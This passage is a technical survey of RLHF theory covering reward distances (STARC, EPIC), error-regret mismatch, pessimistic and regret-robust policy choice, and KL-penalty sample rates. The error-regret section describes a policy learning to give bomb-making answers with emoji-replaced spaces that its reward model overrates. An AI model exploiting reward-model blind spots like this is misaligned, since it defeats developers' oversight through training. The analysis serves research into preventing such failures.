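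EPIC cannot give a bound of this form. Suppose two rewards share a large component that depends on a coin flip no action can influence, and their remaining components are tiny and opposite. Their EPIC distance is close to zero because the shared component dominates the correlation. Yet the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other, so optimising the wrong one loses the entire available range of policy value. STARC avoids this problem because its canonicalisation removes the coin-flip component before the distance is measured.

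The distance also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. There is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition and has a loss of at least L times the range times d($R_1$, $R_2$). A large distance therefore guarantees that some training run on the fitted reward could cause a large loss in true reward, but not that the greedy policy loses anything. With fitted rewards of 2, 1, −1 and 0 in the running example, the greedy policy still picks A, but training that moved a policy from C to D would raise the fitted reward and lower the true one.

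Any two distances with both bounds are equivalent up to constants, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose $d_1$ satisfies the lower bound with constant $L_1$, and $d_2$ satisfies the upper bound with constant $U_2$. For any two rewards, some pair of policies has a loss of at least $L_1 d_1$ times the range, and the same loss is at most $U_2 d_2$ times the range. Hence $d_1 \le (U_2/L_1)\,d_2$. Swapping the roles of the two distances gives the reverse inequality. (An extra condition in the definition handles rewards under which all policies are equally good.)

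Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is essentially the complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. This is true up to constants, but the theorems only show that the constants U and L exist. Both depend on the environment, and if U is 1,000, the distance must be below 0.001 for the upper bound to guarantee anything.

How well the distances predict actual losses is therefore partly an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonicalisation above. Replacing the Euclidean norm with a sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

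In a simulated robot arm, a larger and continuous environment, the distances had to be estimated by sampling. The estimate was 0.90 for two rewards that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for a reward and its exact opposite. These estimates are far too inaccurate to use in the regret bound, but they still ranked four test rewards in the expected order, so they are useful for deciding which of several reward models is closest to a known reward.

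STARC also gives no rate in the number of human choices. Its theorems take two reward functions as given and contain no n, d or K. Skalse and Abate, who use STARC metrics to study how well behavior reveals a reward, likewise do not consider finite samples. To get a rate, one has to bring in an estimation bound such as Lemma 3.1. Since c is linear, a linear reward with a small parameter error also has a small error after canonicalisation, and normalisation at most doubles the relative error:

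$$d(\hat R,R^*) \le \frac{2\,\|c(\hat R)-c(R^*)\|}{\|c(R^*)\|}.$$

If the data cover every direction, the STARC distance therefore shrinks like √(d/n), where d is again the number of features. Dividing by ‖c(R*)‖ makes the bound weak when the true reward barely distinguishes between policies. Even a small reward error can then reverse their ranking, although the loss in the original units of reward is small.

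## Why can an accurate reward model still produce a bad policy, and what repairs it?

Training a reward model lowers its average error over the data. Rare responses hardly affect that average, so the model can be badly wrong about them and still do well on every test drawn from the same data. Training a policy then favors responses with a high fitted reward, which can include responses the model overrates as well as good ones.

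Searching for the highest score makes this worse. Suppose a million responses are equally good, and each fitted reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-scoring response will then be overrated by nearly 0.5 on average. If the errors are larger on rare responses, the top-scoring response will usually be a rare one.

### What a small average error guarantees

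The 2ε bound avoids this problem by limiting the error on every response, but training limits only the average error. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in a LessWrong summary of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, study what a low average error can guarantee. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model with low training error whose best policy has high regret.

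Let μ(s, a) be the share of the training data in which action a is taken in state s (for a language model, response a to prompt s). Fluri and colleagues measure reward error as the average absolute error over μ, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure regret as the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies, so it lies between 0 and 1. A data distribution is "safe" for a tolerance ε and a target q if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below q.

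If μ gives every state-action pair a positive probability, some tolerance is always small enough. Their Proposition 3.2 gives a sufficient one:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(r)}\cdot\mu_{\min}\cdot q.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the data give to any pair. Rearranging turns this into a Lipschitz bound:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(r)}{\text{range}(J)}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\cdot\varepsilon.$$

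The constant grows without limit as $\mu_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest pair, approaches zero. The case of a single prompt shows why. The loss is at most x + y, where x is how much the fit underrates the best response and y is how much it overrates the response the policy chooses. These two errors contribute at least $\mu_{\min}(x+y)$ to the average error, so x + y can be as large as the average error divided by $\mu_{\min}$. Fluri and colleagues show that their condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on $\mu_{\min}$.

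In the earlier example, A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose A, B and C each make up 33% of the data and D makes up 1%. If a reward model is exact except that it overrates D by 3, it scores D level with A, and the policy may pick D, the worst response. The model's average error is 0.03, or 1% of the range of rewards. The proposition rules out this outcome only for errors below 0.7%. If D made up 0.01% of the data, both the model's average error and the proposition's limit would be a hundred times smaller.

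The bound is useless for a language model. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has probability at most 10^−470. Guaranteeing regret below 10% would require an average error below 10^−471.

### Bad policies that the data barely cover

One might instead fix a realistic tolerance ε and ask which data distributions are safe. By Proposition 3.3 of Fluri and colleagues, a distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least q and the distribution gives less than ε total probability to everything that policy does.

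The proof constructs a reward model that equals the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's state-action pairs, where its rewards are very high. Setting them to the highest true reward is enough. Each error is then no larger than the full range of rewards, and errors occur on less than a fraction ε of the data, so the average error is below ε. The bad policy receives the maximum fitted reward at every step, so no other policy scores higher under this model.

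Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in plain English with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could rate the emoji version highly with almost no increase in its training error, and the policy could then learn to give that answer.

In some problems, every data distribution is unsafe. This happens when there are at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least q, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. Their probabilities under the data distribution add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has probability no greater than ε. With a tolerance of 1% (ε = 0.01), a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. Collecting more data on one style reduces the share of data on the others.

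Fluri and colleagues also give an exact test for training without a penalty. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. In the running example, ruling out D takes four of them. One is μ(D) > ε, which prevents the fit from raising D to A's level. Another is 2μ(D) + μ(A) > 3ε, which prevents it from raising D by 2 and lowering A by 1. A developer cannot use the test in practice because writing down the list requires knowing the true reward.

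A penalty for leaving a reference policy does not remove the problem. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal under the penalty, a small enough reward error guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference. But Theorem 4.2 shows that a distribution is still unsafe if it gives the actions of some worst possible policy a total probability of at most ε/(1+C), where C depends on the penalty and the problem. The bad actions must be rarer than without a penalty because the fitted reward needs a larger error to outweigh it.

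Theorem 6.1 applies this to RLHF, where people compare responses drawn from the reference policy and training includes a KL penalty. If, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some sufficiently bad response a small enough positive probability, then there is a reward model that predicts people's choices to within ε and still leads to a regret of at least q. Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition, because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of all responses.

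Such an error can dominate the policy's output while barely raising the reward model's average log loss. Under a KL penalty, the trained policy's probability for a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(η × fitted reward). For a response with a reference probability of one in a million to make up more than half of the policy's output, its fitted reward must exceed that of the others by about 13.8/η. The response appears in about two of every million comparisons. With η = 1, the mistake adds about 0.00003 to the average log loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 per comparison for random guessing.

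### Would real training produce such a reward model?

Under this definition, a single bad reward model, even one that training would never produce, makes a data distribution unsafe. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they treat training as a black box and that deep learning often does better than its worst case. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Theorem 6.1 includes RLHF's loss and penalty, but it too covers every reward model with a low loss, not just the one that training is likely to find.

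This is a serious limitation because a network that has learned to give bomb-making instructions a low reward would have to treat the same instructions with emojis separately, although the two probably have similar internal features. With a linear reward, the construction may be impossible, because changing the weights to raise one response's reward also changes the rewards of others. To show that the problem is more than theoretical, one needs a case where ordinary fitting produces the bad reward model.

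Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues provides one, the four-response problem from the first section, in which the greedy policy's expected loss never falls below 0.1, however large n is. There is one prompt, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). No response has the third feature, so the third weight only makes the weights sum to zero.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
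| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 questions and a₂ with a₃ in one. The first pair differs only in the second feature, so all the information about the first weight comes from the comparison of a₂ with a₃. In that comparison, the person chooses the worse response, a₂, with probability 1/(1+e), or about 0.27. When that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is positive, although its true value is −1. The fitted model then scores a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, because each of these pairs differs only in the first feature. The greedy policy therefore picks a₁ or a₂, and its true reward is at least 1 below that of the best response.

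The expected loss is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues' proof covers only n above 500, but the same reasoning works for smaller n unless a₁ beats a₂ so often that the cap on the weights forces the first weight below zero. That happens with probability at most about 2%, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

This reward model is very accurate by the usual measure. With 100,000 comparisons, the first weight is off by about 2.4, but this adds less than 0.01 to the root-mean-square error on compared pairs. No adversary chose the reward model, and the true reward is linear. But the example works only because people compare a₂ with a₃ just once, however large n is. If even 1% of the questions compared them, the greedy policy would eventually choose a₄.

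### Choosing a policy by its worst plausible value

Zhu and colleagues repair this with pessimism, which leaves the fitted reward as it is and changes how the learner chooses a policy. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Form a confidence set that contains every weight vector θ within the caps whose data-weighted distance from $\hat\theta$ is at most f, where f is the error bound in Lemma 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true θ*.
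2. Compute the worst-case value of each policy over the set. With ψ(π) again the average feature vector of a policy's responses, and v a fixed reference vector, this value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta}\,\theta^\top(\psi(\pi)-v)=\hat\theta^\top(\psi(\pi)-v)-f\,\|\psi(\pi)-v\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case value.

The last term in the formula penalizes uncertainty and is large when the data contain little information about the direction ψ(π) − v. The table applies the formula to the four responses, with n = 100,000, v = 0 and δ = 0.05, after a₂ has won its comparison with a₃. It uses the explicit constants of Guoxi Chen and colleagues for f and assumes the second weight is estimated exactly.

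| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 28.1 | −26.7 |
| a₂ | −1 | 1.36 | 28.1 | −26.8 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The greedy policy picks a₁, while the pessimistic one picks a₄. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ shrink the penalty for a₄ like 1/√n but leave those for a₁ and a₂ at about 28, because they provide no information about the first weight. (The formula ignores the caps on the weights. Including them would make the two large penalties smaller without changing the choice.)

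With fewer than about 80,000 comparisons, the penalty for a₄ exceeds 0.1, and the pessimistic policy usually chooses a₃ instead. That choice is only 0.1 worse, but the example shows how slowly a method can improve when it relies on a cautious error bound.

### The guarantee for pessimism

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\|\psi(\pi^*)-v\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

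The proof splits the difference into the same three brackets as the 2ε bound, but uses the worst-case value in place of the fitted value. Subtracting v shifts every policy's true value by the same amount, so it cancels. The middle bracket again cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value. If the confidence set contains θ*, the last bracket, $\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$, cannot be positive either, because the minimum over the set is at most the value at θ*. That leaves the first bracket, $J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)$, which is at most 2f times the coverage factor of the best policy.

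With greedy choice, the main danger is the last bracket, which measures how much the fitted reward model overrates the policy that training picked. Pessimism removes this term without any data about that policy. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the algorithm does nearly as well as every policy that the data cover well. But if the best response is rare in the data, a pessimistic algorithm may never find it.

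The reference vector v is necessary because choices reveal only differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the two responses from the first section, (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose comparison leaves the first weight unknown. With v = 0, the coverage factor of the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though people compared these two responses. If v is the feature vector of the second response, subtracting it from the first gives (0, 1), and the coverage factor is at most 1.

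Subtracting v can change which policy the algorithm picks, because the algorithm takes a separate minimum over θ for each policy. Zhu and colleagues write that the subtraction does not change the resulting policy, which is true for any single θ. In effect, v is a baseline, and the algorithm moves away from it only when the data show an improvement. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data. In their four-response problem, that is the vector of a₂, which appears in every question. With this baseline, the large penalties fall on a₃ and a₄, so the algorithm picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 at every sample size. The theorem still holds, but its coverage factor grows like √n, which cancels the benefit of more data. "Covering one good policy" therefore means having comparisons that link it to a sensible baseline.

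Apart from κ, this rate matches the lower bound of order Λ√(d/n) from the previous section (Theorem 3.10), where Λ is the coverage factor with v = 0. The proof of the lower bound uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, one response is slightly better or slightly worse than another, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of the questions include it. Each prompt therefore gets about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons, too few to detect a gap smaller than about Λ√(d/n), so any method picks the wrong response for a substantial share of the prompts.

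Zhu and colleagues also simulated the four-response problem 100 times at each sample size, with n from 10 to 500. As n grew, the data-weighted error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, but the greedy policy remained bad. These results confirm the theorem on a problem built to separate the two methods, but they don't show how often pessimism helps on other problems. With the wide confidence set used for the table, pessimism would usually still pick a₃ at n = 500, so results at realistic sample sizes depend heavily on the set's width.

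For neural networks, the confidence set has no simple formula, and Zhu and colleagues point to approximations. One is to keep the trained policy close to the original, as InstructGPT did. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis gives a theoretical reason for doing this.

### Covering one policy or all of them

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the difference between greedy and pessimistic learners with a choice among several options of unknown reward. Suppose the data include many observations of a good option but only a few of a bad one. The bad option may have the higher average by luck, and a greedy learner would then pick it. A greedy learner therefore needs enough data on every option, whereas a pessimistic learner's loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best one.

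The gap between these requirements can be enormous. Suppose there is one prompt, and the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of e over the data, with positive and negative errors that average zero. The error on a response that makes up a share μ of the data can then reach $e\sqrt{1/\mu-1}$. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives bounds of the same form for many prompts:

$$\text{greedy: } 2e\sqrt{C_{\text{all}}-1}, \qquad \text{pessimistic: } 2e\sqrt{C^*-1}.$$

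C* measures coverage of the best policy, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is a coefficient for all policies together. Both take the place of 1/μ. If the best response makes up 10% of the data and the rarest makes up one in a million, the pessimistic bound is 6e and the greedy bound is about 2,000e. The greedy coefficient also depends on the class of reward models, so it can be smaller when responses share features. However, the pessimistic method requires the learner to know e and the coverage of every policy it considers.

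Pessimism also improves the bound of Fluri and colleagues. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider every reward whose average absolute error over the data is at most ε, now in units of reward. They prove that the policy with the highest worst-case value over these rewards loses at most 2ε times the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to that response's share of the data. In the example where D makes up 1% of the data, ε is 0.03 and A's share is 33%, so this policy loses at most 0.18, while the greedy policy can lose 3.

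### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A learner that can request new comparisons, rather than rely on a fixed dataset, can fill gaps in the data instead of avoiding them. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair of responses whose feature difference is worst covered by past data, which is close to how M-AUPO starts each set. In the four-response problem, this learner would not keep comparing a₁ with a₂, because the first weight would soon be far more uncertain than the second.

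Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, study a practical version of this problem, in which a service has a budget of n comparisons to learn which of several language models would give the answer people like best for each prompt. After a short phase of random comparisons, the algorithm picks two models for each new prompt with a probability proportional to m(1 − m), where m is its current estimate of the chance that one beats the other. It therefore compares closely matched models more often. After the last comparison, it picks the routing policy with the highest estimated value.

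Roy and colleagues prove that the expected regret of this method is of order 1/√n and that no method can improve on that order. Their main conditions are that no model beats another with near certainty and that the estimated win probabilities converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a rate many machine-learning methods can achieve. The reward doesn't have to be linear. In their simulations and on three benchmark datasets, the method found the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling did.

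The guarantee needs no separate coverage condition because the sampling rule provides coverage. For the four responses above, about 15% of the rule's questions would eventually compare a₂ with a₃, whereas the failing design included that comparison only once. Under uniform sampling the share would be 17%, so in this example broad coverage solves the problem and the weighting adds little. The weighting can even waste questions. It gives the largest shares, 19% each, to a₁ against a₂ and a₃ against a₄, although the order of a₁ and a₂ doesn't affect which response is best.

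This approach works much better for a short list of models than for the space of all possible responses. People can compare only responses that some language model produces, so a response that no model produces is missing from the comparisons until training makes it likely.

### Protecting against regret instead of low value

Maximizing the worst-case value can be too cautious, so Wang and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. A policy's regret under a given reward is how far its value falls below that of the best policy for that reward. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), chooses the policy whose largest regret across all plausible rewards is smallest. In the basic version, a reward is plausible for a prompt if its absolute differences from the fitted reward, summed over all responses, are at most a budget b.

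Under this version, the worst-case value of a policy is its fitted value minus b times the largest probability it gives any single response. This penalty does not depend on which responses have high fitted rewards, but the worst-case regret does. The policy that minimizes the worst-case regret has a "water-filling" form. It gives each response other than the top one a probability proportional to how far its fitted reward exceeds a threshold, and gives the top response the rest. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses get some probability.

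Suppose the fitted rewards for responses A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the budget is 2. Maximizing the worst-case value gives A and B 50% probability each. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives A 75% and B 25%. If the fitted rewards are correct, the first policy loses 0.5 and the second loses 0.25. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based policy is at least as good as the value-based one whenever the fitted reward ranks the responses correctly. The greedy policy would lose nothing in that case, so the theorem only shows which of the two cautious policies loses less when neither is needed.

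The comparison can reverse when the data cover some responses poorly. If D makes up 1% of the data, as before, and the average absolute error may be as large as 0.1, D's true reward could be as high as 9, so always picking A risks a regret of 7. Under Wang and colleagues' formula for this kind of uncertainty, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret picks D 35% of the time, although D has the lowest fitted reward. The policy with the highest worst-case value always picks A. Poor coverage also weakens their regret bound, which depends on how well the data cover every policy that could plausibly be the best. They reduce this problem by considering only policies close to the reference policy.

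For language models, Wang and colleagues turn the regret objective into a bonus that they add to the rewards of sampled responses, with a budget that grows as the policy moves away from the reference. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on one reward model and scored it with a larger one. Over five runs, the average score rose by as much as 1.43 during training, compared with 1.27 for the same method without the bonus and 0.79 for the version based on worst-case value. A simpler variant, which gives the bonus to only one response in each group, reached 1.17, less than training without any bonus. The improvement therefore depends on both the regret objective and how it is approximated. They also used a stronger reward model's scores to set the budget and tune the method, and a developer with only human choices would not have those scores.

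## How does a penalty for leaving the reference policy change the rate?

A KL penalty can greatly reduce the number of human choices needed to train a policy. Halving the lost value takes about four times as many choices without the penalty, but twice as many are enough with it once the loss is small. However, the loss in the second case includes the penalty and is measured against the best policy under that penalty, which usually earns less true reward than the best policy overall.

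### The regularized objective and its solution

Under a KL penalty, the aim is to maximize

$$J_\eta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under the reference policy. A small η means a strong penalty. Li and Yan (2025) report in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best value of 1/η for InstructGPT was about 0.01 to 0.02, so η was about 50 to 100. These values depend on the scale of the reward, because doubling all rewards has the same effect on the policy as doubling η.

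The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_\eta(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp(\eta\,r(s,a))}{Z(s)},$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^\eta$. With η = 1 and a uniform reference policy, this is the Plackett-Luce formula again, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. As η grows, the policy approaches the greedy one, provided the reference policy gives the best response some probability.

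The penalized policy changes smoothly with the reward. When only one response's reward rises, its probability p rises at the rate ηp(1 − p), a formula that *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses in its proofs. In the earlier example, changing A's fitted lead over B from 0.001 to −0.001 switched the greedy policy entirely. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, the same change moves the probability of A only from 0.50025 to 0.49975. With η = 1,000, it moves from 0.73 to 0.27, so small errors can still change the policy a lot when the penalty is very weak.

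### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Take a single prompt. Solving the formula for $\pi_\eta$ for the reward and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$J_\eta(\pi)=\frac1\eta\log Z-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta).$$

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero at $\pi_\eta$ and negative everywhere else, so $\pi_\eta$ is optimal. The policy $\hat\pi_\eta$ computed from the fitted reward therefore has a regularized loss of exactly $\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\eta\,\|\,\pi_\eta)$.

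To relate this to the reward error $e=\hat r-r$, consider the policies $\pi_t\propto\pi_\eta\exp(t\eta e)$. They lead from the ideal policy at t = 0 to the learned one at t = 1. Let $A(t)=\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[\exp(t\eta e)]$. Its derivatives are $A'(t)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e]$ and $A''(t)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)$, and integration by parts gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\eta\,\|\,\pi_\eta)=A'(1)-A(1)=\int_0^1 t\,A''(t)\,dt.$$

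The weights t integrate to ½, so the integral equals half the value of A″ at some point between 0 and 1. Hence, for some intermediate policy $\pi_t$,

$$J_\eta(\pi_\eta)-J_\eta(\hat\pi_\eta)=\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_\eta\,\|\,\pi_\eta)=\frac\eta2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e).$$

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the variance unchanged, so the identity doesn't depend on this constant, which human choices cannot reveal. The loss is quadratic in the reward error because a small error shifts the policy proportionally, and a smooth objective has zero slope at its maximum.

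The table applies the identity to two responses, A and B, with a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and a true reward gap of 1.

| Fitted gap | Probability of A | Regularized loss | True reward, relative to the ideal regularized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.0042 | −0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.0010 | −0.020 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.00095 | +0.019 |
| 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.0037 | +0.037 |

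Halving an error of 0.2 in the gap cuts the regularized loss to about a quarter, but only roughly halves the change in true reward. The true reward rises when the fit exaggerates the gap, because the policy then picks the better response more often. The regularized objective still falls, because the extra KL penalty exceeds the extra reward.

The older linear bound still holds too. The penalty terms cancel in the three-part split behind the 2ε bound, so the regularized loss is at most the spread of the error, its largest value minus its smallest. The variance is at most a quarter of the squared spread, which gives

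$$\text{regularized loss}\le\min\Big(\text{spread},\ \frac\eta8\,\text{spread}^2\Big).$$

The quadratic bound is the smaller one only when the spread is below 8/η. For η = 50, that means below 0.16.

### From squared error to a number of choices

The squared error of a fitted reward shrinks like d/n, so the regularized loss does too. In the earlier example with 100 features and LB = 1, suppose η = 1 and people compare pairs drawn from the reference policy. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no intermediate policy gives a response more than e², or 7.4, times its reference probability. The variance in the identity is therefore at most 7.4 times the variance under the reference policy, and the variance under the reference policy is half the mean squared error on compared pairs. With this bound, the large-sample formula gives about 18,000 comparisons for a regularized loss of 0.1 and 180,000 for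 0.01. For the greedy policy, the formula gave 570,000 comparisons for a loss of 0.1 in true reward, and would give 57 million for 0.01.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this idea into a theorem. Earlier researchers had included the penalty in the objective but analyzed it with the three-part split, so they still needed a number of samples of order 1/ε² for a regularized loss of ε. Zhao and colleagues lowered this to order η/ε for small ε. (Their version of the identity has η in place of η/2, which affects only constants.)

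They also proved a lower bound. For η above 4 and ε below 1/256, there are problems on which every algorithm needs at least a constant times

$$\min\Big(\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\log N$$

samples, where log N measures the size of the class of possible rewards and is roughly d for linear ones. The two rates cross at ε = 1/η. For a target of 0.002, the faster rate reduces the number of samples a hundredfold when η = 5, but only tenfold when η = 50. Once η exceeds 1/ε, the improvement is gone. The same lower bound holds when the data are pairwise preferences.

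### Coverage and two rounds of sampling

The identity uses the variance under an intermediate policy, but the data give it under the reference policy, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example, a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a fitted reward that is too high by 13.8/η, which is enough for it to make up half of the policy's output. If η = 1 and all responses are in fact equally good, the regularized loss is 6.2, but using the variance under the reference policy would give only 0.0001.

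Zhao and colleagues therefore assume coverage. Their coefficient D² is the largest possible ratio of the squared error on a single response to the average variance of the error under the reference policy, after subtracting the best constant for each prompt. If the responses share no features, D² is about a million in this example. For linear rewards and a well-chosen reference policy, it can be as low as a constant times d.

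A simple analysis would multiply the sample size by D². They avoid this by collecting data in two rounds:

1. People judge responses from the reference policy, in a number of questions of order η²D². The developer fits a reward and computes the regularized policy for it.
2. People judge responses from this intermediate policy, in a number of questions of order η/ε.
3. The developer refits the reward to all the data and computes the final policy.

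The first round only has to bring every reward within 1/η of the truth. After that, every policy on the path between the ideal policy and the final one gives each response at most e⁴ times its probability under the intermediate policy. Errors on the second round's data therefore bound the loss up to a constant factor. Ignoring log N and constants, with η = 5, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two rounds need 2,500 and 5,000 questions. If coverage multiplied the whole sample size, the total would be 500,000.

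For preference data, the size of both rounds also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because of the curvature problem in Lemma 3.1. Still, the scheme suits human labeling, since it needs only one policy update between two batches of questions. Zhao and colleagues also consider another condition, which requires the reference policy to cover only policies within a certain KL distance of it. Under this condition, the coverage coefficient again multiplies η/ε, and they leave open whether this can be avoided.

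### Coverage without a second round

If the data are fixed in advance, a pessimistic reward estimate reduces what they must cover. When the fitted reward never exceeds the true one, the average of e² along the path of policies is largest at the ideal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses pessimism to obtain the 1/ε rate under this condition, and also proves that the sample size must grow in proportion to the coverage of the ideal policy. Its main analysis assumes noisy observations of the reward itself, but it extends the analysis to pairwise comparisons.

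Other penalties can remove the coverage coefficient altogether. An f-divergence penalizes the average of f(π/π_ref) under the reference policy, and KL is the case f(x) = x log x. The KL penalty's curvature at response a is 1/(ηπ(a)), so it is weak where the policy puts most of its probability. If instead f″ is at least α everywhere, as for the chi-squared divergence, the curvature is at least $\alpha/(\eta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. The loss is then at most

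$$\frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2],$$

and data from the reference policy measure exactly this average. Zhao, Ji and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of order η/(αε) for such penalties, without pessimism. The target policy changes with the penalty, however. A chi-squared penalty punishes large increases in a rare response's probability much more than KL does, so the ideal policy makes less use of rare good responses.

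The KL penalty also provides some coverage by itself. For rewards between 0 and 1, no regularized policy can change a response's probability by more than a factor of $e^\eta$. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, used this fact to obtain the 1/ε rate from pairwise preferences without optimism or pessimism. Their policy samples from the regularized solution for the fitted reward, with no adjustment for uncertainty, which is close to what developers do. Despite the title, this policy is not greedy in the sense used here. However, the bound contains the factor $e^\eta$, which is about 5 × 10²¹ at η = 50.

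For small problems without shared features, the dependence on η is now known almost exactly. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider S prompts with M possible responses each. Let C be the largest ratio of the ideal policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regularized loss in the worst case is

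$$\min\Big(\frac{\eta\,SMC}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SMC}{n}}\Big).$$

With ten prompts, ten responses per prompt, C = 10 and a million samples, the loss is on the order of 0.001 at η = 1. It grows in proportion to η until η reaches about 32, then levels off at about 0.032. Each sample here is a noisy reward. If the samples were choices between responses instead, the loss would have an added factor that depends on the reward range.

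### The fast rate and the true reward

A policy can have almost no regularized loss and still earn much less reward than the best policy. In the two-response example, the ideal regularized policy picks the worse response 27% of the time, so it loses 0.27 even if the fitted reward is perfect. In general, if a* is the best response to a prompt,

$$r(a^*)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_\eta}[r]\ \le\ \frac1\eta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)}+\text{regularized loss}.$$

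This follows from comparing $\pi_\eta$ with a policy that always picks a*. The first term on the right is that policy's KL penalty, which is 6.9/η if the reference policy gives a* a probability of one in a thousand. For language models, any single response has a tiny probability, so a* can stand for a group of near-best responses.

η must therefore be of order 1/ε to guarantee a true reward within about ε of the best. The sample size η/ε then becomes 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. The fast rate is useful if the developer considers leaving the reference policy harmful, for instance because it makes the text less fluent. If the developer cares only about true reward and uses the penalty just to help training, the fast rate doesn't reduce the number of choices needed.

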